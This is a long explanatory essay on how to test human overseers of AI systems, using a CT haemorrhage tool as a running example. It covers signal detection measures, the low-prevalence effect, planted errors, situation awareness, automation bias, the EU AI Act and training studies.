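Even a radiologist who knows the tool's weak spots may misread its output for a patient. Comprehension questions can test this, and the most useful ones require some arithmetic. For example, the radiologist could be told that one scan in ten shows a bleed, and that the tool flags 95% of the scans with a bleed and 10% of those without, and then asked how likely a bleed is when the tool flags a scan.

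Out of 1,000 scans, 100 show a bleed, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. A flagged scan has a 95 ÷ 185, or about 51%, chance of showing a bleed. For an unflagged scan, the chance is 5 ÷ 815, or about 0.6%. People who say that a flagged scan has a 95% chance of showing a bleed have ignored how rare bleeds are, a mistake psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how base rate neglect interacts with appropriate reliance on AI when one outcome is much rarer than another. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which people had trouble interpreting probabilities and even a system's stated accuracy.

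For a haemorrhage probability of 0.3, the tester should instead ask about how many of 100 scans with this score show a bleed. If the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often bleeds occur, the answer is 30. Although 0.3 may sound low, it is three times the usual rate and a good reason to look again. If the tool isn't well calibrated for this hospital's scanners and patients, the answer is different, and the tester needs local data to find it.

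A tester can also ask questions that need no numbers, such as whether the lack of a flag means that the tool found nothing or could mean that it failed to process the scan, and whether a highlighted region marks the bleed itself or only the part of the image that most affected the result. Questions like these are easy to score, but people can memorise the answers, so the tester should change the figures and cases each time.

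### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations to a system's outputs in the hope that people will understand them better. Whether a study finds that explanations help can depend on how it measures success. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argued that nobody can measure interpretability directly, only its effects, such as whether people follow a model's predictions, can simulate them (say what the model will predict) or can find its mistakes. In its experiments, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at simulating it. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. This makes it harder to justify using simulation as a test of oversight, because the two abilities moved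 in opposite directions.

Part of the problem may be that explaining how a system reached an answer may not reveal when the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) instead gave people short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. These helped people identify the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. For the CT tool, the equivalent would be a note that it often mistakes calcium for blood, which seems more useful than another heat map.

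*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction it comes with by revealing them in stages within the same decision. This matters because an explanation might improve the decision or only make the person more confident in it. The paper concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task, and that evaluations should measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an explanation feature helps radiologists because a similar one helped people with a different task. It would have to run the prediction task and the comprehension questions with and without the feature.

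### Passing the tests and missing the error

The main objection to all these tests is that a person could pass every one and still miss errors at work, like the engineer who built the CT tool but can't see a bleed. Even a radiologist who reads scans well may pass and then miss errors, because routine work doesn't prompt people to think about the tool's failures the way a prediction task does.

The evidence also suggests that knowledge only partly protects people from an AI's errors. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) had people look for defects in video games, some with an AI's descriptions and some with extra reference knowledge as well. When the AI was wrong, its users' accuracy fell significantly, and the extra knowledge reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. That knowledge concerned the task more than the AI's weaknesses, so this is only indirect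 evidence about the tests described here. Physicians with AI training have also made worse diagnoses when a chatbot's advice was wrong. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings of their AI knowledge didn't predict how they managed their use of a chatbot. This is further evidence against relying on self-ratings, but it doesn't show that tested knowledge is useless.

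None of these studies gave overseers a prediction task and then counted the errors they missed at work, so the size of the gap is unknown. Verí also found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents, such as limiting their permissions and recovering from their mistakes. Until such research exists, a good understanding score shouldn't count as evidence that someone catches errors. A bad score is more informative, because a radiologist who doesn't know that the tool fails on scans taken after surgery has no special reason to check them, and may catch its errors only by luck or by reading every scan with equal care.

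### When the system changes

An understanding score also goes out of date when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports that updating an AI to be more accurate can make the human and AI perform worse together, if the new version fails where users had learned to trust the old one. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

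Suppose the old CT tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans and the new one on 940. The update corrects 70 old mistakes but introduces 30 new ones, so the new tool is still right on 870 of the 900 scans that the old one read correctly, a compatibility of about 97%. The other 30 scans account for half of the new tool's 60 mistakes, and an experienced radiologist has the least reason to check them.

Radiologist A's score shows how this can affect a test result. Suppose an update makes the tool read the blurred scan correctly but misread the sharp image with no bleed. The tool would still be right on three of the six scans, but the Brier score for A's original predictions would rise from 0.09 to 0.29, which is worse than the score for answering 0.5 every time.

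A hospital doesn't have to repeat every test after an update. General knowledge of AI isn't affected, and comprehension questions need new answers only if the outputs have changed, for example because the manufacturer moved the threshold for a flag. For the prediction task, the hospital can run the old test scans through the new version and rescore the stored predictions. If the scores drop, the hospital needs to tell the radiologists about the new weak spots and retest them with fresh scans. A major update requires some fresh scans even if the scores don't drop, because the old scans may have missed the new errors.

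## Detecting errors and abnormal behaviour

A radiologist who knows where the CT tool tends to fail still has to notice when it fails on the scan in front of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably, and they propose studying this with signal detection theory. The theory describes how people tell a signal, such as a submarine on a radar screen, from background noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output, such as a bleed the CT tool missed or one it reported where there was none.

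Suppose a radiologist reviews the tool's output on 200 scans, and the tester has made 40 of the outputs wrong. The radiologist objects to 28 of the wrong outputs and to 16 of the right ones.

| | Radiologist objects | Radiologist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit: 28 | Miss: 12 |
| Output is right | False alarm: 16 | Correct rejection: 144 |

A "correct rejection" means that the radiologist rightly rejects the idea that there is an error, and so accepts the output. The hit rate H is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, and the false alarm rate F is 16 ÷ 160 = 0.10.

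### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Each output gives the radiologist some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. The theory assumes that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one, further along the scale, for wrong outputs. The radiologist draws a line somewhere on the scale and objects to everything beyond it. Two numbers describe the result:

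d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before objecting and negative for someone who objects readily.

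For this radiologist, d′ = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81 and c = −½ (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38. The radiologist distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones fairly well but is somewhat reluctant to object.

The percentage of correct decisions would mix the two together. This radiologist is right on 172 of the 200 scans, or 86%. A colleague who catches 33 of the errors but also objects to 29 correct outputs is right on only 82%. Yet the colleague's d′ is about 1.85, practically the same, and c is about 0, so the colleague is equally good at telling errors from correct outputs and just objects more readily. Somebody who never objects would be right on 80% of the scans. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same problem with research on AI-assisted decisions. Studies usually measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and neither measure shows whether the AI's design has changed how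 much evidence people require.

The formulas fail when someone catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z of 1 or 0 is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, so that

H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (number of errors + 1),

and likewise for F. Catching all 40 errors then counts as 0.988. The correction has a side effect when the test contains many more right outputs than wrong ones. With 40 wrong and 160 right, somebody who never objects gets a d′ of 0.49 instead of 0, so a tester should look at the raw counts as well.

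Even 200 scans give only a rough estimate of the first radiologist's d′. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 2.3, mostly because there are only 40 errors.

### What the same rates mean at work

In routine use, far fewer than one output in five should be wrong. Suppose that 2% are wrong and that the radiologist's hit and false alarm rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 outputs, the radiologist objects to 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones. Only 14 of the 112 objections, or one in eight, are justified.

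Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a formula for the best place to draw the line, which in simplified form is

best threshold = (share of outputs right ÷ share wrong) × (loss from a false alarm ÷ loss from a miss).

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, so a threshold of 2 means objecting once the evidence is twice as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. The radiologist's threshold is e raised to the power d′ × c, which is about 2. In the test, where right outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one, this threshold is ideal if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. At work, where right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, it is ideal only if a miss is about 25 times as bad. If missing the tool's error could leave a brain haemorrhage untreated and a false alarm takes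 a few minutes of a colleague's time, a miss is probably more than 25 times as bad, and this radiologist should object more often, even though seven in eight objections are already mistaken. A hospital therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate before it can set a pass mark for c.

### Why people miss rare errors

The calculation for 1,000 outputs was optimistic, because people's hit rate falls when errors become rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this with simulated baggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

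Experts at work have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session. The group missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed at work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The false positive rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

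Those rates give a c of 0.16 at work and −0.28 in the laboratory. Sensitivity was also lower at work (1.37 against 1.79), but with only 50 cancers this may be noise. The settings differed in how often cancer occurred, and the radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

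*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled a much larger body of evidence, 62 comparisons from 29 publications, which also points to the criterion. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the real effect may be smaller.

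If the first CT radiologist's criterion shifted at work by as much as it did in the mammography study, from 0.38 to 0.82, they would catch about 11 of the 20 errors instead of 14, and false alarms would fall from 98 to about 42. The radiologist would miss nearly half of the errors despite being as able to recognise them as before. This is a good reason to report d′ and c separately, since training people to recognise errors better would do little about a strict criterion. A test in which one output in five is wrong also probably overstates the hit rate of someone who works with outputs of which one in fifty is wrong.

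### Long watches and reliable systems

Operators may also miss more errors the longer they monitor a system. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

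Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Some early experiments found that people stayed equally sensitive but became more reluctant to report, while others found a real loss of sensitivity, possibly because events came faster. Klein and Feltmate describe another possibility, that people stop looking. Someone who daydreams for ten minutes makes no hits and no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on searches with rare or common targets and attribute most missed rare targets to daydreaming. So a high c doesn't always mean that an overseer saw something suspicious and did not report it.

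The laboratory results may not apply to radiologists, though. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The experts were as likely to detect a cancer late in a session as at the start, even after more than two hours for most of them. As sessions went on, they recalled fewer women for further tests (4.7% at the start and 3.2% by the 200th woman) and spent less time on each woman's mammograms. Their criterion again seems to have become stricter, but in England this did not detectably reduce the number of cancers found. A similar Norwegian study did find slightly fewer detections as sessions went on.

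Findings from airport security screening are also mixed. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, cites a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under high workload and then fell faster. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite another study in which screeners who could work for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, did as well as those limited to 20 minutes.

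Pace and control probably explain some of the difference. A radiologist who opens one scan at a time is closer to the mammography experts, while someone who watches a live display of an AI agent's actions and can't pause it is closer to Mackworth's observers. An employer can learn little from a short test at the start of a shift about how well someone will monitor the live display.

Errors are harder to detect when a system has worked well for a long time. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks. People missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This is complacency, which means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that checking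 outputs afterwards fails when a system is highly reliable, and that designers should reserve some decisions for people instead. The mammography results suggest that this claim is too broad to cover all expert work. But a hospital that tests its radiologists in the week it installs the CT tool will measure them when they are most suspicious of it, so it should test them again after the tool has worked well for some months.

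### Planting errors in routine work

Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by planting errors in operators' real work. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must complete further training.

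Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images a fair assessment requires, the researchers split each screener's results into halves, correlated the halves, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula:

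new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of the existing test and k is how many times longer the new one is. At first, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is better for decisions about individuals, needed 357. By the last half-year those figures had doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728. The average hit rate had risen to around 90%, so the screeners' scores had bunched together near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images before this happens.

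By the same formula, seeding would be slow in a hospital. If 20 seeded errors give a reliability of 0.57, about 135 would give 0.9. A radiologist who reads 30 scans a day, with an error planted in 2% of them, would need about 225 working days to see that many. Screeners look at so many bags that they saw an average of 345 planted threats in half a year.

The scores seem to reflect real detection ability. In covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with actual prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had 1.48 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise 79% to about 85%. The scores are useful evidence, but the link is too loose for planted images to replace covert tests. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and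 none in another.

Planted errors can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might then learn to spot these flaws instead of the threats themselves. In a later simulated screening task, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found artefacts in only one image in six. Threats that lined up badly with the other items in the bag were easier to detect, but the effect of artefacts was small compared with other influences. With the CT tool, a planted error might be recognisable because the patient has no earlier scans or the report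 is worded slightly differently.

Airports also count only hits and misses on the planted images, so false alarms don't affect a screener's score. To calculate d′ and c, a hospital would have to plant correct outputs as well and count how often radiologists objected to them.

Planting errors also changes how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added 50 displays with a T and feedback to a block of 250, the students found more of the original Ts, with no increase in false alarms. The extra displays seem to have worked by making targets appear more common. In another experiment, people searched for both T and O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people didn't get better at detecting the other one.

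This helps an employer that wants fewer missed errors, but it makes an unbiased measurement harder to get. If 2% of the CT tool's outputs are wrong and the hospital plants errors in another 2%, radiologists will see twice as many errors as the tool makes. Their score will measure how well they work while the planting continues, and they may do worse once it stops. Planting only large bleeds could also make them better at spotting large bleeds but not small ones. Planting errors isn't always the best use of effort, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

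Feedback also needs care. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right increases the shift towards missing rare targets, probably because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback given only on planted errors can make errors seem more common than they are.

Mistakes planted in live medical work could hurt patients, so Evans and colleagues used old cases with fictitious names and record numbers, and blocked them from official reporting. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. A hospital could test oversight of the CT tool in the same way by adding a wrong output to a completed case, which is much safer than altering the output for a waiting patient. The forced error mode that AESIA recommends is another form of seeding.

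### Asking overseers what is going on

An AI system can behave abnormally without giving a wrong output on any one case. The CT tool might stop processing scans from one scanner without alerting anyone, so that urgent patients stay at the bottom of the reading queue. To notice this, the radiologist needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Human factors researchers test for it in two main ways, both of which involve asking people questions during a task.

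Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for aviation. The tester freezes a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens, asks questions about the situation and checks the answers against the simulator's record. A radiologist might have to say which waiting scans the AI tool hasn't processed, why a particular scan moved up the queue, and which patient will wait too long if nothing changes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation, respectively, and the score for each is the share of correct answers.

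In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), from Francis Durso and colleagues, the operator keeps working with the screens on. The tester asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew it or knew exactly where to look. The delay before the operator accepts the question is a rough measure of workload.

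If a radiologist overlooks the failed scanner, the seeded test records only the miss. The questions can help explain it by showing whether the radiologist didn't notice the unprocessed scans or noticed them but thought they were normal. These two problems need different remedies. The questions also produce data during the long periods when nothing goes wrong.

SAGAT relies on memory, so a radiologist who sensibly leaves the queue on the screen instead of memorising it may score badly. SPAM avoids this problem but interrupts work that is still going on. With either method, a question about unprocessed scans may prompt the radiologist to start checking for them, so the tester should include plenty of questions about other things. Researchers dispute whether situation awareness is a single construct, so it makes sense to report the answers alongside hits and false alarms rather than in place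 of them.

### Checking text from language models

A scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, but a chatbot's report may contain 30 statements, three of them unsupported. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats each statement as a separate case. Correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. With so few errors per document, the half-case correction has a large effect on the hit rate. Someone who catches all three errors scores 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875, so the tester has to combine many documents to get a meaningful d′. For agents, which take actions as well as write text, the paper also counts cancelling an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm. An overseer who doubts such an action should raise the concern with whoever is entitled to decide.

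*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information participants received before the task and the layout during it significantly changed how well they detected errors.

AI agents often provide a step-by-step account of what they did, and a long, confident account might make the person checking it less vigilant. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, using five language models as overseers instead of people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements, and it could always see the evidence. The researchers varied only the account of how the recommending AI had reached its answer and whether each review named its restaurant.

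Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But longer accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations, with false alarms rising from 58% to 96% in the most affected model. Naming the restaurant on each review reduced this problem without removing it, and the two most advanced models hardly changed. On a test that contained only errors, every model would have scored as nearly perfect because false alarms would not have been measured.

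Human overseers might react differently, because they get tired and may not read a long account. However, the experiment is easy to repeat with people, and its design suits a test of overseers who supervise agents. Testers would keep the answer and the evidence the same, vary the account, and measure whether d′ or c changes.

### Unfair outputs

All of these scores depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory also works for unfair outputs, provided that somebody first chooses a standard of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The hiring software shortlists 40 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. This is fair if the standard is equal selection rates among qualified applicants, because the software shortlisted 80% of them in each group. It is unfair if the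 standard is equal selection rates among all applicants, because the software shortlisted 40% of the men and 20% of the women. An overseer who objects to the shortlist scores a false alarm under the first standard and a hit under the second.

The law doesn't settle which interpretation of fairness to use. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an overseer at the company using the software would be bound by the developer's interpretation, and notes that the accepted interpretation may change over time. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has affected an overseer's decision.

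For individual decisions, a more precise standard is that similar people should get similar results. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) turn this into software that assists the overseer. In their invented example, a university scores applicants for a doctoral programme on their grades, a test result and the ranking of their previous university. The standard sets a limit on how much two scores may differ, depending on how much the two applicants differ:

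difference in scores ≤ f(difference between applicants).

The software looks for a slightly different applicant, real or hypothetical, whose score would break the limit, and warns the overseer if it finds one. A tester could use the same rule to build an answer key, by planting scores that break it among scores that don't. The d′ would then measure how well the overseer detects violations of this rule, but not whether the rule is the right one. Choosing the function f is itself a judgement about fairness, so the tester should name the standard when reporting the score. Where people seriously disagree about the standard, the tester could score the same answers under each one.

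### Faults that no single case reveals

In the hiring example, nobody who reviewed one application at a time would see that the software shortlists twice as many men as women. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns over days or weeks. Drift is a typical case for systemic oversight.

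Suppose the CT tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A radiologist who reads 100 scans should expect four errors instead of two, but there was already a 14% chance of four or more at the old rate. Over 1,000 scans, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, and chance would almost never produce 40 at the old rate. An individual radiologist, however skilled, can't reasonably detect the change within a few days, but a safety officer with the whole department's figures could. That depends on somebody having recorded the errors, and the radiologists may have missed about 30% of them.

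The safety officer needs a different test from the radiologist's, because testing radiologists on single scans doesn't show whether the officer would notice a rise in errors over time. The tester could prepare a series of weekly reports, plant a rise in errors in some of them, and count hits and false alarms by report. The number of weeks the officer takes to notice also matters, because the tool keeps making the extra errors in the meantime.

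## Resisting automation bias and overriding the system when it is wrong

A radiologist who can recognise bleeds on head scans may still accept the CT tool's result when it misses one. They may have looked less carefully because the tool had already given an answer, or seen the bleed and decided the tool was more likely to be right. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, and a test that covers only one may mismeasure how well someone resists the bias.

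### Commission and omission errors

A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong output, such as when the tool marks a calcium deposit as a bleed and the radiologist reports a bleed. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system gave no alert, such as when the tool doesn't flag a small bleed and the radiologist doesn't find it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) links omission errors to relying on a decision aid's alarms instead of monitoring for oneself, and commission errors to relying on its recommendations.

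When a tool displays an explicit "no bleed" result, a radiologist who wrongly accepts it makes an error that is hard to classify, because the radiologist has both followed a wrong output and missed something the tool didn't flag. The tester can settle this in advance by treating an explicit result on the screen as a recommendation and a missing flag as no recommendation.

The radiologist can avoid commission errors only by checking the findings that the tool flags, but avoiding omission errors takes much more time because it means reading every unflagged scan as carefully as if there were no tool. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may find omission errors especially hard to prevent, because some of the time saved comes from looking less at unflagged scans. Alberdi (2009), prompted by a case in computer-assisted cancer detection, analysed how omission errors arise among people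 who use alerting tools.

### When an error counts as automation bias

A person may make the same mistake as an AI because the case is hard, not because of automation bias. Suppose 100 radiologists read a scan with the help of an AI tool. The tool misses a faint bleed, and so do 40 of the radiologists. If 35 out of 100 similar radiologists miss it without the tool, the tool accounts for about five of the 40 misses. If ten miss it without the tool, the tool accounts for about 30. The tester needs a comparison group that works without the AI to tell these situations apart.

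Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an early experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the aided students' failures.

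Researchers can also compare each person's performance with and without AI, as in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases both ways. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations made with it. Accuracy was worse with the AI than without it in 32 observations, but only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The other 20 may partly reflect chance, since people don't always give the same answer to the same case twice.

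Those 12 observations are 0.2% of the total but 10% of the 120 cases in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is the better measure of how well pathologists resist wrong outputs, but it may understate how often they gave up a correct answer. Pathologists would presumably have got some of the 120 cases wrong without the AI, so in those cases they had no correct answer to give up.

### What a duty of awareness can achieve

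Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to take measures that actually make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They warn that providers may instead treat the Act's requirement that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias as a duty to notify people. A manufacturer could then add a paragraph about automation bias to the CT tool's manual and do nothing more.

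This reading fits the article's purpose better than it fits the wording. A provider could reply that lawmakers would have explicitly required a reduction in bias if they had wanted one. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the weak wording may reflect how little researchers know about what causes automation bias and how to remedy it.

The duty to address automation bias also doesn't match who can reduce it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital controls training and workload, which also affect the bias. Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think its requirements for competence, training and support could plausibly include a duty of awareness, at least where the hospital controls the causes.

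The duty would be difficult to enforce. Awareness is an internal state, so a court might treat automation bias as evidence that the provider had failed to create awareness of it. But a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. An expert witness could instead look at records, such as time stamps that show a radiologist approving reports too quickly to have read the scans. That would be evidence of inattention, though a slow approval wouldn't prove that the radiologist had exercised any judgement.

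If the manufacturer keeps warning radiologists about over-reliance, they may also start rejecting the tool's correct findings. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act's one-sided focus on over-reliance gives providers an incentive to warn too much.

The duty also has a gap, because a provider can keep some systems out of the high-risk category if they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. An employer might buy such software to double-check a recruiter's shortlist. If the recruiter defers to the software anyway, the reason for the exemption no longer holds, but the duty to address automation bias never applied. Awareness of the bias also doesn't guarantee that a human really made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated under the EU's data protection law, even with an aware overseer, if the system's output was decisive.

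The duty is probably most useful as a reason for standards bodies to demand better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best approach, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

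People's own accounts of how much they rely on an AI only roughly predict what they do, although a questionnaire would be easier to run. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show who resists bad advice, because someone who often follows the AI's advice isn't necessarily making a mistake.

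### The forced error mode

The proposal from AESIA, the Spanish regulator, comes closer to testing resistance to automation bias. Its guide, which is not legally binding, recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs under controlled conditions. The hospital would use this mode before introducing the system and again for training, then analyse how people respond.

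In one of its examples, an AI-controlled insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. In another, a system for awarding social aid suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and an official has to correct it. Both exercises require people to supply the correct output, which is more demanding than clicking "reject".

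AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, with data and cases like those in real use. This is safer than planting errors in live work, but it loses the advantage of surprise.

The guide leaves most of the test design to the hospital and sets no pass mark. Both of its examples involve wrong recommendations, so a hospital that copied them would test only for commission errors. To test for omission errors, it would also have to include scans with bleeds that the CT tool leaves unflagged. As in any test with seeded errors, the hospital would need some correct outputs, and it would also need radiologists to read the same scans without the tool. Otherwise, a radiologist who misses a very faint bleed because they can't see it might get a poor score for automation bias.

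### Whether training helps

AESIA's idea of using forced errors for training has some experimental support. Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the tank levels, gas flows and other readings themselves, while doing two smaller tasks.

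The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training. The test after training lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
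|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The results for the first missed fault are good evidence that awareness and resistance are different abilities. Everyone had been warned, but four in five of the students who had received only the warning didn't notice the fault in time. After that failure, they did almost as well as the others. The experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless, because every group received one.

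Training on missed faults did not prevent commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues measured complacency separately, by recording how many of the relevant readings each student checked before starting a repair. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of these readings during the earlier faults, and those who followed it had checked 49%. But about a fifth of those who followed it had checked everything they needed to prove the aid wrong, so more checking wouldn't have helped them.

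An earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Bahner and colleagues report that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while the aid reported no fault. The effect of training therefore seems specific to the kind of failure people experience. A hospital that trains its radiologists only on false flags shouldn't expect them to find more unflagged bleeds. However, the experiments were small and had short follow-up, and each student faced only one wrong diagnosis in the test, so the percentages are imprecise.

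*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both problems, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This is more pessimistic than the spacecraft results, but compatible with them if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some of the students who had seen the aid fail still missed faults.

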